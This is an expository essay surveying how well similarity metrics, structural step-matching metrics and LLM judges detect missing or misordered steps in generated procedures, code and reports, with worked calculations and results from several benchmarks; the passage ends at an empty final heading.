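*Automatic Evaluation of Information Ordering* (Lapata, 2006) tested whether tau agrees with human judgment. Lapata rearranged the sentences of eight short news texts in eight ways each and had 179 people rate how comprehensible the results were. The ratings had a correlation of 0.45 with tau, which is moderate support for using tau to measure how well a text reads. The study did not test whether tau measures if a procedure works, which can depend on the order of a single pair of steps.

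Lapata's formula assumes that both texts contain the same items. If the candidate lacks some, researchers often apply tau only to the steps that match, so it can't detect omissions. MISSING has four steps that match the reference, in the right order, so its tau is a perfect 1. A candidate with only two of the reference's steps, in the right order, would also get 1. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), which compares the reasoning that language models produce in different languages, therefore interprets tau alongside a separate similarity score. High tau with low similarity means the matching content is in a consistent order but incomplete.

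Kanda and colleagues, who didn't test reordering, also define tau over matched steps, but their tau fell to 0.81, 0.61 and 0.44 as they deleted more steps. For workflows of five to seven steps, the average share of steps left at each deletion level is 0.83, 0.61 and 0.44. The close match suggests that their program also penalizes missing steps, and that tau in the deletion test mostly measured the share of steps left.

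Another solution is to combine tau with a score for content. *A Persian Vision-Language-Action Dataset and Benchmark* (Pourasghari, Sadidpour and Roustaei, 2026) does this for household plans based on a photograph. Its content score gives zero for every missing or surplus step, and its order score is tau, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Shuffling the steps of 233 plans lowered the order score from 1.000 to 0.531, so that score clearly detects a shuffle. But order makes up only 30% of the total, so a plan with perfect content and randomly shuffled steps would still get about 0.86. With perfectly matched steps, MISSING would also get 0.86, and SWAPPED would get 0.97 even though its one swap is fatal.

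### More than one right order

When a task allows several orders, tau can score a valid order lower than an invalid one. For example, a set of instructions might cover a soup and a salad, with four steps for each dish and neither dish depending on the other. If the reference makes the soup first and a cook makes the salad first, 16 of the 28 pairs are reversed and tau is −0.14. If the cook follows the reference but serves the soup before heating it, only one pair is reversed and tau is 0.93.

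A garment can often be assembled in many valid orders. The 22 patterns in the sewing study had an average of 1,709 valid assembly trees each, with averages ranging from 3.6 for skirts to about 5,017 for shirts. That is too many references to write by hand, so Geiger and colleagues wrote a short set of rules for each pattern, and a program uses these rules to generate all the valid trees. The tree score compares the candidate with every valid tree and keeps the best result. This works only if the instructions name each piece by its label and join no more than two pieces per step, which ordinary instructions often don't do.

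In its ideal form, Chain F1 applies the same idea to workflows by comparing a candidate with every order that the reference's dependencies allow. The number of these orders can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so Kanda and colleagues used only the order in which the reference lists its steps. Using one order makes no difference when the steps form a single chain, as they do in most of their workflows, but it can penalize a valid order when the workflow branches.

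Researchers can also restrict a test to procedures that have only one valid order. Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, asked language models to put shuffled recipe steps back in order. They first had an LLM select recipes that require a strict order, which left 1,740 of 5,000. Besides tau, they measured the share of steps in exactly the right position, the longest series of steps in the right relative order (gaps allowed), and the number of edits needed to correct the sequence.

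These measures can differ widely for the same output. Given three worked examples in its prompt, Llama-3.1-8B put only 45% of steps in the right position, but its longest correctly ordered run covered 73% of the steps, and its tau was 0.83. For a seven-step recipe, a tau of 0.83 means about two of the 21 pairs of steps are reversed, but it doesn't show whether the order of those pairs matters.

The recipe that Anika and Miah use to illustrate the task shows how hard it is to find procedures with a single valid order. It mixes a batter in two steps, puts apples in a buttered dish, spreads the batter over them, bakes the dish, and ends with "serves 4-6", which isn't an action. A cook could put the apples in the dish first without harm, but this lowers tau to 0.73. Baking the apples before spreading the batter would spoil the dish, yet tau is higher, at 0.87.

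The strictest measure counts only exact matches with the reference order. Rahmani and colleagues used it for the reordering task in StepBench, where the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, restored the order of 63.0% of procedures. It restored only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps, but still scored 76.6 out of 100 on them when the score was based on the number of edits. Rahmani and colleagues point out that a different order can still be a valid plan when some actions can trade places. Some of the model's "wrong" orders would therefore work, but an edit-based score can't identify which ones.

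## In which tasks have high similarity scores gone to outputs that do not work?

In most of the tests described so far, researchers took a good text and deleted or shuffled its steps. The mistakes language models make may look quite different. To find out whether broken outputs from real models also get high scores, researchers have to score the outputs and separately check whether they work. This is easiest with computer programs, because anyone can run them.

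A program is also a procedure. The computer carries out its instructions in a set order, and one missing line can make it useless. But a failed test doesn't show what went wrong, since a function without its last line, one with two lines swapped, and one with a plus sign where a minus should be can all fail the same test. The three studies of code below don't separate these faults, so they are evidence about broken programs in general, and nobody knows how many of those programs lacked a step.

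### Programs that fail their tests

Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, had ten language models attempt short Python problems from two collections, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (257 problems). Each problem comes with a reference program and a few test cases. Naik counted a model's program as correct if it passed every test, and also scored its similarity to the reference program. These are the results for six of the models.

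| Model | HumanEval: passed | HumanEval: BERTScore | MBPP: passed | MBPP: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.5% | 0.914 | 80.2% | 0.911 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 65.2% | 0.904 | 61.9% | 0.910 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 50.0% | 0.893 | 49.4% | 0.861 |
| StarChat2-15B | 36.6% | 0.570 | 53.3% | 0.893 |
| WizardCoder-13B | 2.4% | 0.858 | 1.2% | 0.861 |
| CodeLLaMA-13B | 1.8% | 0.835 | 2.7% | 0.868 |

WizardCoder solved four of the 164 HumanEval problems and GPT-4 solved 109, but their average BERTScores differ by only 0.056. Even if WizardCoder's four working programs had perfect scores, the 160 that failed would still average 0.854.

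These models are now old, so their pass rates don't represent current models. The rates also may not be a fair measure of how well the old models could program. When a model fails nearly everything on both sets, the cause may be formatting, since one line of ordinary English in the wrong place stops a Python program from running. If so, many of the failed programs could have been close to working even though they didn't run, and their high similarity to the reference would be less surprising.

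Whether 0.858 is a high score depends on the scale, as with the policy brief. If these are raw scores from the default English model, rescaling turns 0.858 into about 0.16 and GPT-4's 0.914 into about 0.49. Even those figures are probably too high, because two unrelated Python programs, which share words such as "def" and "return", are likely to have more in common than two random English sentences.

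BLEU, by contrast, scored some programs too low. On HumanEval, it gave WizardCoder's programs a suitably low 0.058, but GPT-4's got only 0.325 even though two thirds of them worked. There are many ways to write a correct program, and most share few 4-grams with the reference.

### Single programs and whole models

Across all 4,210 programs, the correlation between BERTScore and passing the tests was 0.10. For CodeBERTScore, a version that uses embeddings from a model trained on code, it was 0.16. A count of changed characters did better than both, at 0.19.

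For a yes-or-no outcome like this, the correlation is

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

where $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average scores of the programs that passed and failed, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the scores, and $p$ is the share that passed. In Naik's data $p$ is about 0.45 and $\sigma$ is 0.118 for BERTScore. The programs that worked therefore scored only about 0.024 higher on average than those that didn't, a fifth of a standard deviation. Some very low scores inflate $\sigma$, but a gap of 0.024 is small on any reading. Someone holding one program with a BERTScore of 0.90 has learned almost nothing about whether it runs correctly.

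The best argument for using these same scores is that they rank whole models fairly well. Across the ten models, the rank correlation between average BERTScore and pass rate is about 0.94 on HumanEval and 0.87 on MBPP. The scores work better for whole models because averaging 164 of them reduces the typical error about 13-fold, from 0.118 to about 0.009, which makes fairly small differences between models visible.

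The models were easier to rank because they were so unequal, with two of them failing almost everything. Even so, the ranking has bad mistakes. On MBPP, CodeGemma and WizardCoder have the same average BERTScore, 0.861, although CodeGemma solved 127 problems and WizardCoder solved three. On HumanEval, StarChat2 has by far the lowest score, 0.570, but solved 60 problems. Naik doesn't explain StarChat2's low score. If about a third of its outputs had been empty and scored 0, its average would be close to that.

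Newer models are harder to rank by similarity. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,800 tasks that required filling in missing code. Hidden tests checked whether each result worked, and cosine similarity measured how close it was to a reference solution. Averaged over the six programming languages, the similarity and pass-rate rankings have a rank correlation of 0.75. GPT-5.5 had the highest pass rate (43.5%) but came fourth on similarity, behind models including Llama 4 Maverick (35.8% pass rate) and Mistral Medium 3.5 (32.1%).

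In one category, the models had to complete complicated nested code. DeepSeek V4 Pro's code was more similar to the reference than GPT-5.5's (0.71 against 0.67) but passed fewer of the tests (32.4% against 51.4%). Kumarappan and colleagues examined DeepSeek's failures and found that its code was often very close to the reference but still did the wrong thing.

So when there are no tests to run, an average similarity score can help someone choose between two models of very different quality, but it is unreliable when the models are about equally good. It also doesn't help the engineer from the first section, who has a single workflow to judge.

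### Can newer metrics replace running the code?

Naik tested embeddings from older, smaller models, so better embeddings might have closed the gap. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) provide a recent check in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, which examines whether models reproduce the logic of programs they were trained on. They gave a model the opening line of a function and some of the code before it, then compared the function it wrote with the original.

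To compare behavior, Meeus and colleagues used an AI coding agent that made up at least eight different inputs, ran both functions on each and recorded the results, including returned values, error messages and changes to files. They counted two functions as equivalent if the results matched for at least 80% of the inputs. The comparison took two to five minutes per function, so a faster substitute would be useful.

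In code, text similarity was a poor guide to whether a function behaved like the original. Meeus and colleagues flagged a function as a near-copy if its BLEU score against the original was at least 0.75, but 66.9% of the flagged functions didn't behave like the original. Some shared mostly standard code or comments with it. The comparison was strict and counted a function as a mismatch even if it returned the right answer in a slightly different format, so not all of these functions were useless.

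They then tried many metrics on one set of Python functions. These included BLEU, metrics that compare code structure, embeddings from recent models with up to eight billion parameters, and LLM judges. None correlated above 0.53 with the share of matching results. That is much higher than the 0.16 Naik found, but the two figures come from different tasks and aren't directly comparable. Most of the function pairs also had no matching results, which makes a high correlation hard to reach.

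A fairer test checks only whether a metric can tell equivalent functions from the rest. Given one equivalent pair and one non-equivalent pair, every metric scored the equivalent pair higher more than 80% of the time, so the scores do contain useful information. But it is hard to set a threshold because only 1.97% of the functions were equivalent.

With a threshold that lets through 1% of the functions that behave differently from the original, the text metrics identified between 26% and 29% of the equivalent functions, and the best LLM judge identified 68%. The structural and embedding metrics also identified far fewer than the judges. In a batch of 1,000 functions, about 20 would be equivalent. A text metric would flag about 15 functions as equivalent, and only five or six of them would be. The best judge would flag about 23, and 13 of them would be equivalent.

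The numbers look this bad partly because the task was so hard. A model that sees only the first line of a function has to guess what the function is for. Models produce many more correct programs when given a full description, so a larger share of the high-scoring programs will work, but the metric is no better for identifying the ones that don't.

### Similarity as an estimate of repair effort

A program that fails its tests can still save a programmer time if it is easy to fix. Naik therefore also compared the metrics with an estimate of editing effort. It uses the edit distance, which is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the candidate into the reference:

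$$\text{edit similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{edit distance}}{\text{length of the longer text}}.$$

CodeBERTScore had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.72 with a measure of how little editing a program needs, but only 0.16 with correctness. Naik concludes that embedding metrics could be useful for estimating the amount of editing needed.

This is a reasonable use, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks from the 0.72 figure. No programmer repaired anything in the study. Edit similarity is also a comparison with the reference, so the result shows that two measures of distance from the same text agree.

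In the database example, the reference has 134 characters without the slashes. MISSING lacks the backup step and one space, 21 characters in all, so its edit similarity is 0.843. This is an accurate estimate of the typing needed, because inserting "back up the database" in the right place repairs the procedure completely. But the administrator first has to realize that the backup is missing, which the score does not reflect.

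REWORDED needs no repair. It has 164 characters, 30 more than the reference, so its edit distance is at least 30 and its edit similarity is at most 0.82. By this measure, it needs more editing than the broken procedure. Edit similarity estimates the work of turning a text into the reference, which equals the work of fixing the text only if the reference is the closest working version.

An engineer who checks every new workflow line by line against the approved one could still use a similarity score to estimate how long the check will take. Skipping the check because the score is high is dangerous, since a very small omission can break the workflow.

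### Reversed conclusions in medicine

Averaging over many outputs made BERTScore more useful for code but didn't help at all in a medical test. For *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) collected 81 published meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. They gave language models the summaries of those studies, asked for an overall conclusion, and compared it with the published one. In one version of the test, they first reversed the factual claims in every summary, so that a treatment that had worked appeared not to.

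None of the models rejected the false evidence. They wrote fluent conclusions that followed from it and were therefore wrong. Three LLM judges graded each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one.

| Model | Judges: true evidence | Judges: reversed evidence | BERTScore: true evidence | BERTScore: reversed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 3.16 | 1.01 | 0.855 | 0.845 |
| O4 Mini | 2.79 | 1.19 | 0.835 | 0.840 |
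| MedGemma 27B | 2.72 | 1.00 | 0.840 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 27B | 2.58 | 0.98 | 0.840 | 0.840 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.72 | 1.03 | 0.840 | 0.845 |

The judges' grades fell by more than half for every model, but BERTScore barely changed. It was slightly higher for the false conclusions in five of the seven models and settings that Ha and colleagues tested, though all these differences are within the margin of error. BERTScore also stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 when the models had no evidence and answered from memory.

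A conclusion that a drug doesn't lower blood pressure shares nearly all its words with a conclusion that it does, so BERTScore gives both about the same score every time. Averaging over 81 conclusions doesn't correct this error, because averaging removes only random error.

The fault in these conclusions was a false claim, with nothing missing or out of order. The researchers put the false claims into the evidence themselves, so the test doesn't show how often models reverse a finding on their own. People with medical training checked some of the judges' grades and broadly agreed with them, but those checks didn't include conclusions from reversed evidence.

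Calling all these scores high would also be misleading. If they are raw scores from the default English model, 0.84 becomes about 0.05 after rescaling, which would mean that BERTScore rated the true conclusions as poorly as the false ones.

### Wrong answers in the kitchen

*Decoding the Metrics Maze* (Frummet and Elsweiler, 2024) studied how well common metrics evaluate conversational answers to questions that cooks ask an assistant in the middle of a recipe. Several of the metrics scored incorrect answers higher than correct ones. The fault in the incorrect answers was again wrong information.

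ROUGE-1 can score a wrong answer above a correct one because it gives every word equal weight. Suppose the reference answer is "fry the onions for five minutes". The answer "fry the onions for fifty minutes" gets the time wrong but shares five of the reference's six words, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.833. "About five minutes should be enough" is correct but shares only two words, so it gets 0.333.

### A missing item in botany

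A recorded case from botany involves an actual omission, though a mild one. In *Beyond BLEU*, Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions in French about plant descriptions. A biodiversity expert rated 100 of the answers from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including accuracy and completeness. The paper prints three of the answers, translated into English, with their scores.

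| Question | The model's answer | Expert's rating for completeness | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which organs does the description mention? | lists nine organs but leaves out the peduncle (the flower stalk) | 4 | 80.0 | 0.96 |
| What is the base of the leaves like? | "wedge-shaped", without the reference's remarks about the leaf tip | 5 | 46.7 | 0.84 |
| What color are the hairs under the leaflets? | white, adding that they are dense and semi-erect | 5 | 22.2 | 0.80 |

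The incomplete answer scored highest by a wide margin. The second answer left out the leaf tip, but nobody had asked about it, so the expert gave the answer full marks. Its ROUGE-L and BERTScore were still much lower than the incomplete answer's. In the database example, leaving out the final check was harmless but lowered the scores more than leaving out the backup, again because the harmless omission was longer.

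Three examples picked to make a point can't show how common this is, so the ratings for all 100 answers are better evidence. Completeness had a correlation of 0.30 with BERTScore and 0.26 with ROUGE-L. Both are statistically significant, so Nainia and colleagues overstate the result when they write that BERTScore doesn't penalize incomplete answers. It penalizes them weakly, accounting for about 9% of the variation in the expert's ratings.

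The correlation might have been higher if more answers had been seriously incomplete. The average completeness rating was 4.53 out of 5, so there were few such answers for any metric to detect. Also, only one expert rated the answers, and another might have rated some differently.

An incomplete list of organs deserves partial credit, unlike an incomplete procedure. If the list omits the peduncle, the other nine organs are still correct and useful, so a score of 0.96 isn't absurd.

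### Plans that nobody carries out

Researchers still compare a plan for weaving a rug, for example, with a reference plan, because it is much harder to check than code, which can be tested, or an answer that a botanist can check against the description. In *MMPlanner*, Tabassum, Guo and colleagues (2025) present a system that writes illustrated instructions. They say that similarity to a reference plan can't verify that a plan completes its task, but they still report three similarity metrics, alongside an LLM judge's grades for whether the steps suit the goal and come in a logical order.

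The table shows two of those metrics for 1,000 wikiHow tasks. The first row is a baseline that uses short step titles instead of full instructions. TIP is an earlier system for writing illustrated plans.

| System | LLM judge | Sentence-BERT similarity | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step titles only | 62.53 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.93 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| TIP | 83.00 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| MMPlanner | 84.43 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

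The judge rated the step titles far below everything else, which Tabassum and colleagues attribute to how little information the titles contain. But the titles tie for the highest Sentence-BERT similarity, and their METEOR score is more than twice TIP's. This is close to the problem of missing steps, because a bare title leaves out details a reader would need to carry out the step.

A likely reason is that the titles come from the same wikiHow articles as the reference plans, so they would share their wording, while the other systems wrote their plans from scratch. This would be the same pattern as with MISSING and REWORDED.

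But the evidence is mixed. The third similarity metric, Word Mover's Distance, did rank the step titles last, and on 1,000 recipes all three metrics did. The judge is also an imperfect standard, since Tabassum and colleagues report that it sometimes gives high grades to plans with many steps deleted. Nobody followed the plans in the table to see which ones worked.

The sewing study gives the most direct evidence about missing and misordered steps in real outputs, although its scores weren't high by the standards of BLEU or BERTScore.

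## What detects missing and misordered steps better, and how reliably?

Comparing whole steps is an obvious improvement on counting words, because each missing step then counts the same, however short it is. The workflow benchmark by Qiao and colleagues does this with two structural metrics, Chain F1 and Graph F1, and Kanda and colleagues used both in their deletion tests.

### Matching whole steps

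To compute either metric, a program embeds each step and calculates the cosine similarity between every reference step and every candidate step. It then chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity, using each step at most once, and discards any pair below a set threshold. Unpaired reference steps count as missing, and unpaired candidate steps count as surplus.

Chain F1 uses the longest list of matched steps that come in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If this list has $l$ steps, the reference has $r$ steps and the candidate has $c$, then

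$$\text{Chain F1} = \frac{2l}{c + r}.$$

Graph F1 replaces $l$ with the size of the largest group of matched steps that have exactly the same arrows between them in both graphs. These are the scores for the database example.

| Candidate | Matched steps | Chain F1 | Graph F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISSING (no backup) | 4 | 0.889 | 0.667 |
| Reference without the check of the new tables | 4 | 0.889 | 0.667 |
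| SWAPPED | 5 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| REWORDED, all steps matched | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| REWORDED, one step unmatched | 4 | 0.800 | at most 0.800 |
| REWORDED, two steps unmatched | 3 | 0.600 | at most 0.600 |

MISSING gets a lower Graph F1 because it has a new arrow from stopping the server to the migration. With that arrow, the shared group can't include both of those steps and has only three steps in total.

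Both metrics give a lower score when steps are swapped, whereas ROUGE-1 does not change, and they give long and short steps equal weight. But they don't weight steps by importance, so leaving out the harmless check lowers the scores exactly as much as leaving out the backup.

Because the matching relies on embeddings, heavy rewording can also make a complete procedure look incomplete, as the last two rows show. If the threshold is 0.6 and "bring the web server back up" has a similarity of 0.58 to "start the web server", the program counts the step as missing, and REWORDED's Chain F1 falls below MISSING's. Lowering the threshold would make the program accept this match, but also some wrong ones. "Restore the database" shares its topic and most of its words with "back up the database", so the program could easily match the two, although restoring overwrites the data the administrator wants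 to keep.

Pourasghari and colleagues removed the threshold from their metric for household plans, so each matched step contributes its actual similarity and an unmatched step contributes zero. One half of the metric multiplies the similarity of the matched steps' verbs by the average similarity of their nouns. If every step in a complete, reworded plan had a verb similarity of 0.8 and a noun similarity of 0.9, the plan's content score would be 0.72. With perfect order, this half of the metric would give the plan 0.80, less than the 0.86 it would give MISSING.

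Without a threshold, one missing step can also cause other steps to be mismatched. The program matches each reference step to the most similar candidate step that is still unmatched. If it goes through the reference steps in order, it matches the backup step to the migration in MISSING, which has no backup. It then has to match the reference's migration to the check, and the reference's check to the restart. The score falls by more than one missing step warrants, and the size of the drop depends on where the missing step belongs in the sequence.

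The metric separated good plans from bad ones in a small test, where eight correct plans averaged 0.883 and eight incorrect ones averaged 0.595. It also detected an improvement that an LLM judge's verdicts couldn't confirm. When Pourasghari and colleagues gave a model similar examples from their dataset, along with other help, its plans' average score on the metric rose from 0.376 to 0.524 across 99 test cases. The share of plans the judge accepted rose only from 21.2% to 25.3%, which could be chance.

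They take this as a sign that their metric is more sensitive. But the examples came with reference plans, so the model may instead have learned to match the references' length and style without writing many more plans that work. A blind test with three human raters gives the metric some support, since its scores tracked their ratings of 79 plans at least as closely as the judge's did. However, the raters scored agreement with the reference plan, and nobody carried the plans out.

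### A reward for completeness and order

Laboratory protocols lend themselves to structural metrics because their steps have a regular form, with an action done to a material under given conditions. In *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models write each step twice, once as a sentence and once as a record with an action, its objects and its parameters. Their metric, SCORE, compares these records with the reference, and they also used it as a reward in training.

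If an output has the right format and its sentences agree with its records, SCORE multiplies two terms. The first compares the number of steps. Let $d$ be the difference between the two step counts, and $M$ be 60% of the reference's count, rounded down but at least 1. As long as $d$ is below $M$, the term is

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi d}{2M}\right),$$

and beyond that it is zero. A ten-step protocol that lacks one step keeps 0.966 of its score on this term. The metric also lowers the score if the steps are very wordy.

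The second term adds either 0 or 1 point for order and up to 1.5 points for detail. The candidate gets the order point if its actions are the same as the reference's, or if one list can be turned into the other by only deleting actions. The detail points depend on whether the matched steps have the right objects and parameters and are close to their original positions.

A perfect copy therefore scores 2.5. If the remaining steps match perfectly, the versions of the database procedure get these shares of that maximum.

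| Candidate | Points for order | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Without the check of the new tables | 1 | 85% |
| MISSING | 1 | 83% |
| SWAPPED | 0 | 59% |
| MISSING with "wait five minutes" added | 0 | 56% |

SCORE detects a broken order much better than it detects an omission. Sun and colleagues designed it this way deliberately, arguing that laboratories sometimes omit or repeat steps but that a disordered sequence makes a protocol invalid. In their example, the reference is "harvest, lyse, centrifuge, quantify", and a protocol that skips the centrifuge step gets full marks for order, which may or may not be fair depending on that step's purpose.

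REWORDED would score zero because SCORE requires identical action words, and none of REWORDED's five verbs matches the reference. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model a list of permitted actions. That is practical in a laboratory, where "incubate" has a settled meaning, but less so for a repair guide.

They also acknowledge that SCORE doesn't yet capture dependencies between steps. An output loses the point for swapping two steps that a technician could do in either order, such as labeling the tubes and thawing the sample, just as it does for putting a migration before a backup.

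### A judge that looks for critical failures

Another approach is to ask a language model whether the procedure would work. Chang and colleagues give this model, the judge, the goal, the reference and the candidate, and ask it to list every critical failure. A failure is critical if it keeps someone from reaching the goal or makes the instructions unusable. It can be an omission, an unwanted extra action, a contradiction, severe vagueness or any other departure from the reference. The judge has to link each failure to particular steps.

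The plan for selling a share in an apartment shows why this might work better than counting. In the reference, the seller notifies the co-owners through a notary, waits 30 days in case they want to buy, and then sells to someone else. In the model's version, a notary drafts the notice, it goes out by letter with a receipt, and the next steps are preparing and signing the sale agreement, with no mention of the 30-day wait.

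Both versions have five steps because Chang and colleagues told the models how many to write, and the model replaced the missing step with more paperwork. BLEU's brevity penalty and SCORE's step count would therefore detect little or nothing. A judge that takes the purpose of the notice into account can still detect that the co-owners never get their chance to buy.

To test such judges, Chang and colleagues had three people label 200 procedures and compared five language models with the majority verdict. The models agreed with the majority in 76.5% to 83.0% of cases, while individual annotators agreed with the other annotators in 84.7% to 88.5%. GPT-5 was the best judge, but using it to grade all 7,000 procedures in the benchmark costs about $15 per run, so the researchers trained a much smaller open model, with eight billion parameters, on 73,000 of its verdicts. The smaller model agreed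 with the human majority in 80.5% of cases. With 200 examples, each of these figures has a margin of error of five or six percentage points, so the differences between the better judges may be due to chance.

An agreement of 80.5% is adequate for comparing models over thousands of procedures, but it is a weak guarantee for any one of them. The small judge caught 79.6% of the procedures that people considered broken and passed 81.4% of those they considered sound. If an engineer used it on 100 new workflows, ten of which were broken, at these rates it would catch about eight and miss two. It would also flag about 17 sound workflows, so about two thirds of its flags would be false alarms.

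Even human annotators agree more on whether a procedure is broken than on where it first fails. Chang and colleagues measured a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.593 for the yes-or-no verdict and 0.307 for the location of the first failure. An engineer should probably treat the judge's explanation as a place to start looking.

Rahmani and colleagues used the same method for StepBench and got slightly better agreement. On 200 generated plans, GPT-5 matched the human majority in 85.5% of cases, and their own eight-billion-parameter judge matched it in 82.5%. They then used the smaller judge to grade complete plans from 12 models in 14 configurations. GPT-5.6 Sol came first, with 92.1% of its plans judged valid, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 84.5%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.6%, and the original Qwen3 4B scored 11.2%.

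The judge's error rates offer a rough check on these results. On the 200 plans, it passed 84.8% of the valid ones and 19.8% of the broken ones. If those rates held for every model, a perfect model would score about 85%, and a model that never wrote a valid plan would score about 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above that range and Qwen3 4B scored below it. Each rate comes from only about 100 plans, so sampling error could explain much of the discrepancy. But the judge may also make different kinds of mistakes with different models, in which case a single agreement figure doesn't show how far to trust any one model's score.

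The judge's instructions allow differences in wording, harmless changes of order and practical extra steps. But their list of critical failures includes a head lice treatment that repeats the shampooing, which is unlikely to make the treatment fail, and a dish whose red lentils soak for 30 minutes instead of eight hours, although red lentils cook well without soaking. Both examples treat a departure from the reference as a failure to reach the goal, the same mistake that many human annotators made in Chang and colleagues' early trials.

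The judge also has to assume that the reference is correct and use as little outside knowledge as possible. This makes its verdicts more consistent, but if the reference lacks a critical step, the judge has little basis for penalizing an output that omits it too. Chang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 whether each of their references would reasonably achieve its goal, and it accepted 96.6%. That leaves a few hundred doubtful references among 7,000, and GPT-4.1 may have wrongly accepted others.

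### A question for each requirement

An evaluator can list what a good answer must contain and ask a judge about each item, rather than asking the judge to find whatever is wrong. For the database example, the evaluator could ask whether the procedure copies the database before running the migration script. The answer is no for MISSING and SWAPPED and yes for REWORDED.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a large scale in *RubricAtlas*, though not on procedures. They studied AI agents that search the web and write long financial reports. They used 3,079 reports by professional analysts to work out which questions each type of report usually answers, such as which strengths set a company apart from its rivals. They then broke each question into small yes-or-no checks, such as whether the report names those rivals. For each question, the judge selects the relevant passages,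 then goes through the checks and must cite a passage for every yes.

In a perturbation test on 30 reports, every passage that answered one chosen question was deleted and the whole report was graded again. For the 27 chosen questions analyzed, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Scores hardly changed for questions whose answers shared none of the deleted text. Adding irrelevant or duplicated text equal to 40% of the reports' length produced no detectable gain.

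This is a far clearer response to missing content than any similarity metric gave, but the score fell for only 20 of the 27 questions with the first judge and 22 with the second. Some of the other questions may have scored zero to begin with, so their scores couldn't fall.

The result also depends on looking at each question separately. Each type of report has about nine questions on average, so if they all count equally, a drop of 0.43 on one of them lowers the report's total by less than five points out of 100. Grading the same report twice produced differences with a standard deviation of about four points, so even here averaging nearly hides the missing part. For a procedure, it would make more sense to fail any candidate that gets a no on a critical step.

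Asking about specific content also made the judges more consistent. The two judges agreed on 85.4% of the individual checks, with a kappa of 0.71 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance). When Wang and colleagues asked the same judges to apply ten general rules about flawed arguments, the typical kappa was 0.16. The settings weren't identical, and finding flaws is harder, but the gap is large.

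Agreement between two judges doesn't mean they are right, however. The first author, a graduate student in finance, made 300 of the same decisions without seeing the judges' answers, and agreed with one judge 74.3% of the time and the other 71.7%. The sample was difficult because it included an unusually large number of cases on which the judges disagreed.

A "yes" answer also shows only that the content is present. Wang and colleagues deliberately score completeness separately from correctness, so a report can pass every check with the wrong figures. Similarly, a database procedure could pass the backup question with a command that doesn't work.

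Someone also has to write the questions. A typical analyst's report covered 54% of the questions that RubricAtlas lists for its type, so a checklist based on one report would miss nearly half. For procedures, this is a reason to compare several good references before deciding which steps are critical. However, a step is not necessarily critical because most references include it. Wang and colleagues themselves say that how often a question recurs does not measure its importance.

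### Can a model tell what isn't there?

With a checklist or a reference, a judge can check for each step in turn. Without either, a model has to detect a missing step when nothing in the text indicates that it is missing. Engineers will often have neither, since many procedures have no approved version.

StepBench has a task on missing steps, but it is easier than detecting an unmarked gap. Rahmani and colleagues removed one step, marked the gap and offered four candidates to fill it, so guessing would score 25%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 78.2%, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 73.6%. Ten of the 14 configurations scored below 50%. The wrong options were hard to rule out, and one was always the most similar step from another procedure. Still, a model that often can't choose the missing step when the gap is marked is unlikely to do well when the gap is unmarked.

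*BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents a model trained to check laboratory protocols without a reference, using only the request and the protocol itself. The model estimates how likely each step is to be wrong and assigns one of four types of error: the wrong action, the wrong object, the wrong parameter, or an unmet condition. The last type, in which a step relies on something no earlier step has provided, is the closest to a missing or misplaced step.

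On 2,649 test protocols, BioPRM found 70.3% of the faulty steps, and 85.0% of the steps it flagged were faulty. Its F1 was 76.9%. Several general models prompted to do the same job did worse. The best of them, Qwen3.8-flash-next, had an F1 of 57.7%, and GPT-6-luna had 47.8%.

Unmet conditions were the hardest type of error. BioPRM found and correctly labeled only 49.0% of them, about 102 of 208, though it may have flagged some of the others as a different type of error. Even though it was trained specifically for this work, BioPRM did much worse on these broken dependencies than on wrong actions.

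The models' false alarm rates differ more when they judge whether a whole protocol contains an error. BioPRM caught 79.6% of the faulty protocols and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the good ones. GPT-6-luna caught almost as many, 75.2%, but wrongly flagged 42.8% of the good ones. If ten of 100 protocols were faulty, BioPRM would raise about eight false alarms and GPT-6-luna about 38.

This comparison favors BioPRM because it was trained and tested on the same kind of errors. Language models created those errors by altering good protocols, and no protocol had more than seven steps. It is still an open question how well BioPRM would find the mistakes that models make on their own in longer protocols.

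The database example shows that checking conditions is also less reliable when no later step depends on the missing one. If a protocol never thaws a sample, a checker can detect the omission at the step that pipettes it. But the migration script runs just as well without a backup, and every step in MISSING has what it needs. To detect this omission, a checker has to know that a careful administrator would want to be able to undo the migration. The request in this example mentions this need, so the checker may catch the omission. If the request were only "update the database", there would be no inconsistency in the text to detect.

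Having a reference helps a judge detect missing steps. With one, GPT-5 caught 87.1% of the failed plans in StepBench's validation, and the judge in the workflow tests also distinguished deletion from rewording. The grading criteria matter too. In the study by Tabassum and colleagues, the judge sometimes overlooked large deletions. It was grading qualities such as relevance and logical order, which the remaining steps can still satisfy.

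### What models learn from these scores

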